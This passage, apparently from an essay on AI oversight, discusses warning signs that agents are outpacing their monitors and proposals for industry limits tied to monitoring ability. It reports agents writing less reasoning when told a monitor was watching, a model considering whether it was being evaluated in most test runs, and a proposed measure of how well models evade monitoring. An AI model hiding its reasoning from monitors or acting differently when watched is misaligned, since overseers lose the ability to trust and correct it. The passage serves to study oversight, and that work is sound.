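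The gap may also be opening if the agent writes down less of its reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A developer could repeat that comparison for each new version and treat a widening difference as a warning. Another warning would be a rise in the difficulty of problems the agent can solve without writing out its reasoning. Good results in such tests are less reassuring if the agent knows it is being tested. In 96% of runs in one AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

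Some signs that the gap is reopening could appear before any behaviour changes. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates its computing power. If companies also reported how much computing power they use to train overseers compared with agents, outsiders could see an imbalance while there was still time to correct it.

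A warning is useful only if the developer acts on it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Kaplan supports shared measures but argues that loss is a poor basis for a limit. Companies could change a model's measured loss by training or testing it differently, and a cap on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. A limit on loss alone would also have treated GPT-4o and o3 as equals. Kaplan would combine several measures, including one of how well a model can evade monitoring. The evasion measure comes closest to measuring the capability gap in oversight. If it rises while the overseer's detection rate stays the same, the developer has good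 reason to pause the agent until the overseer catches up.
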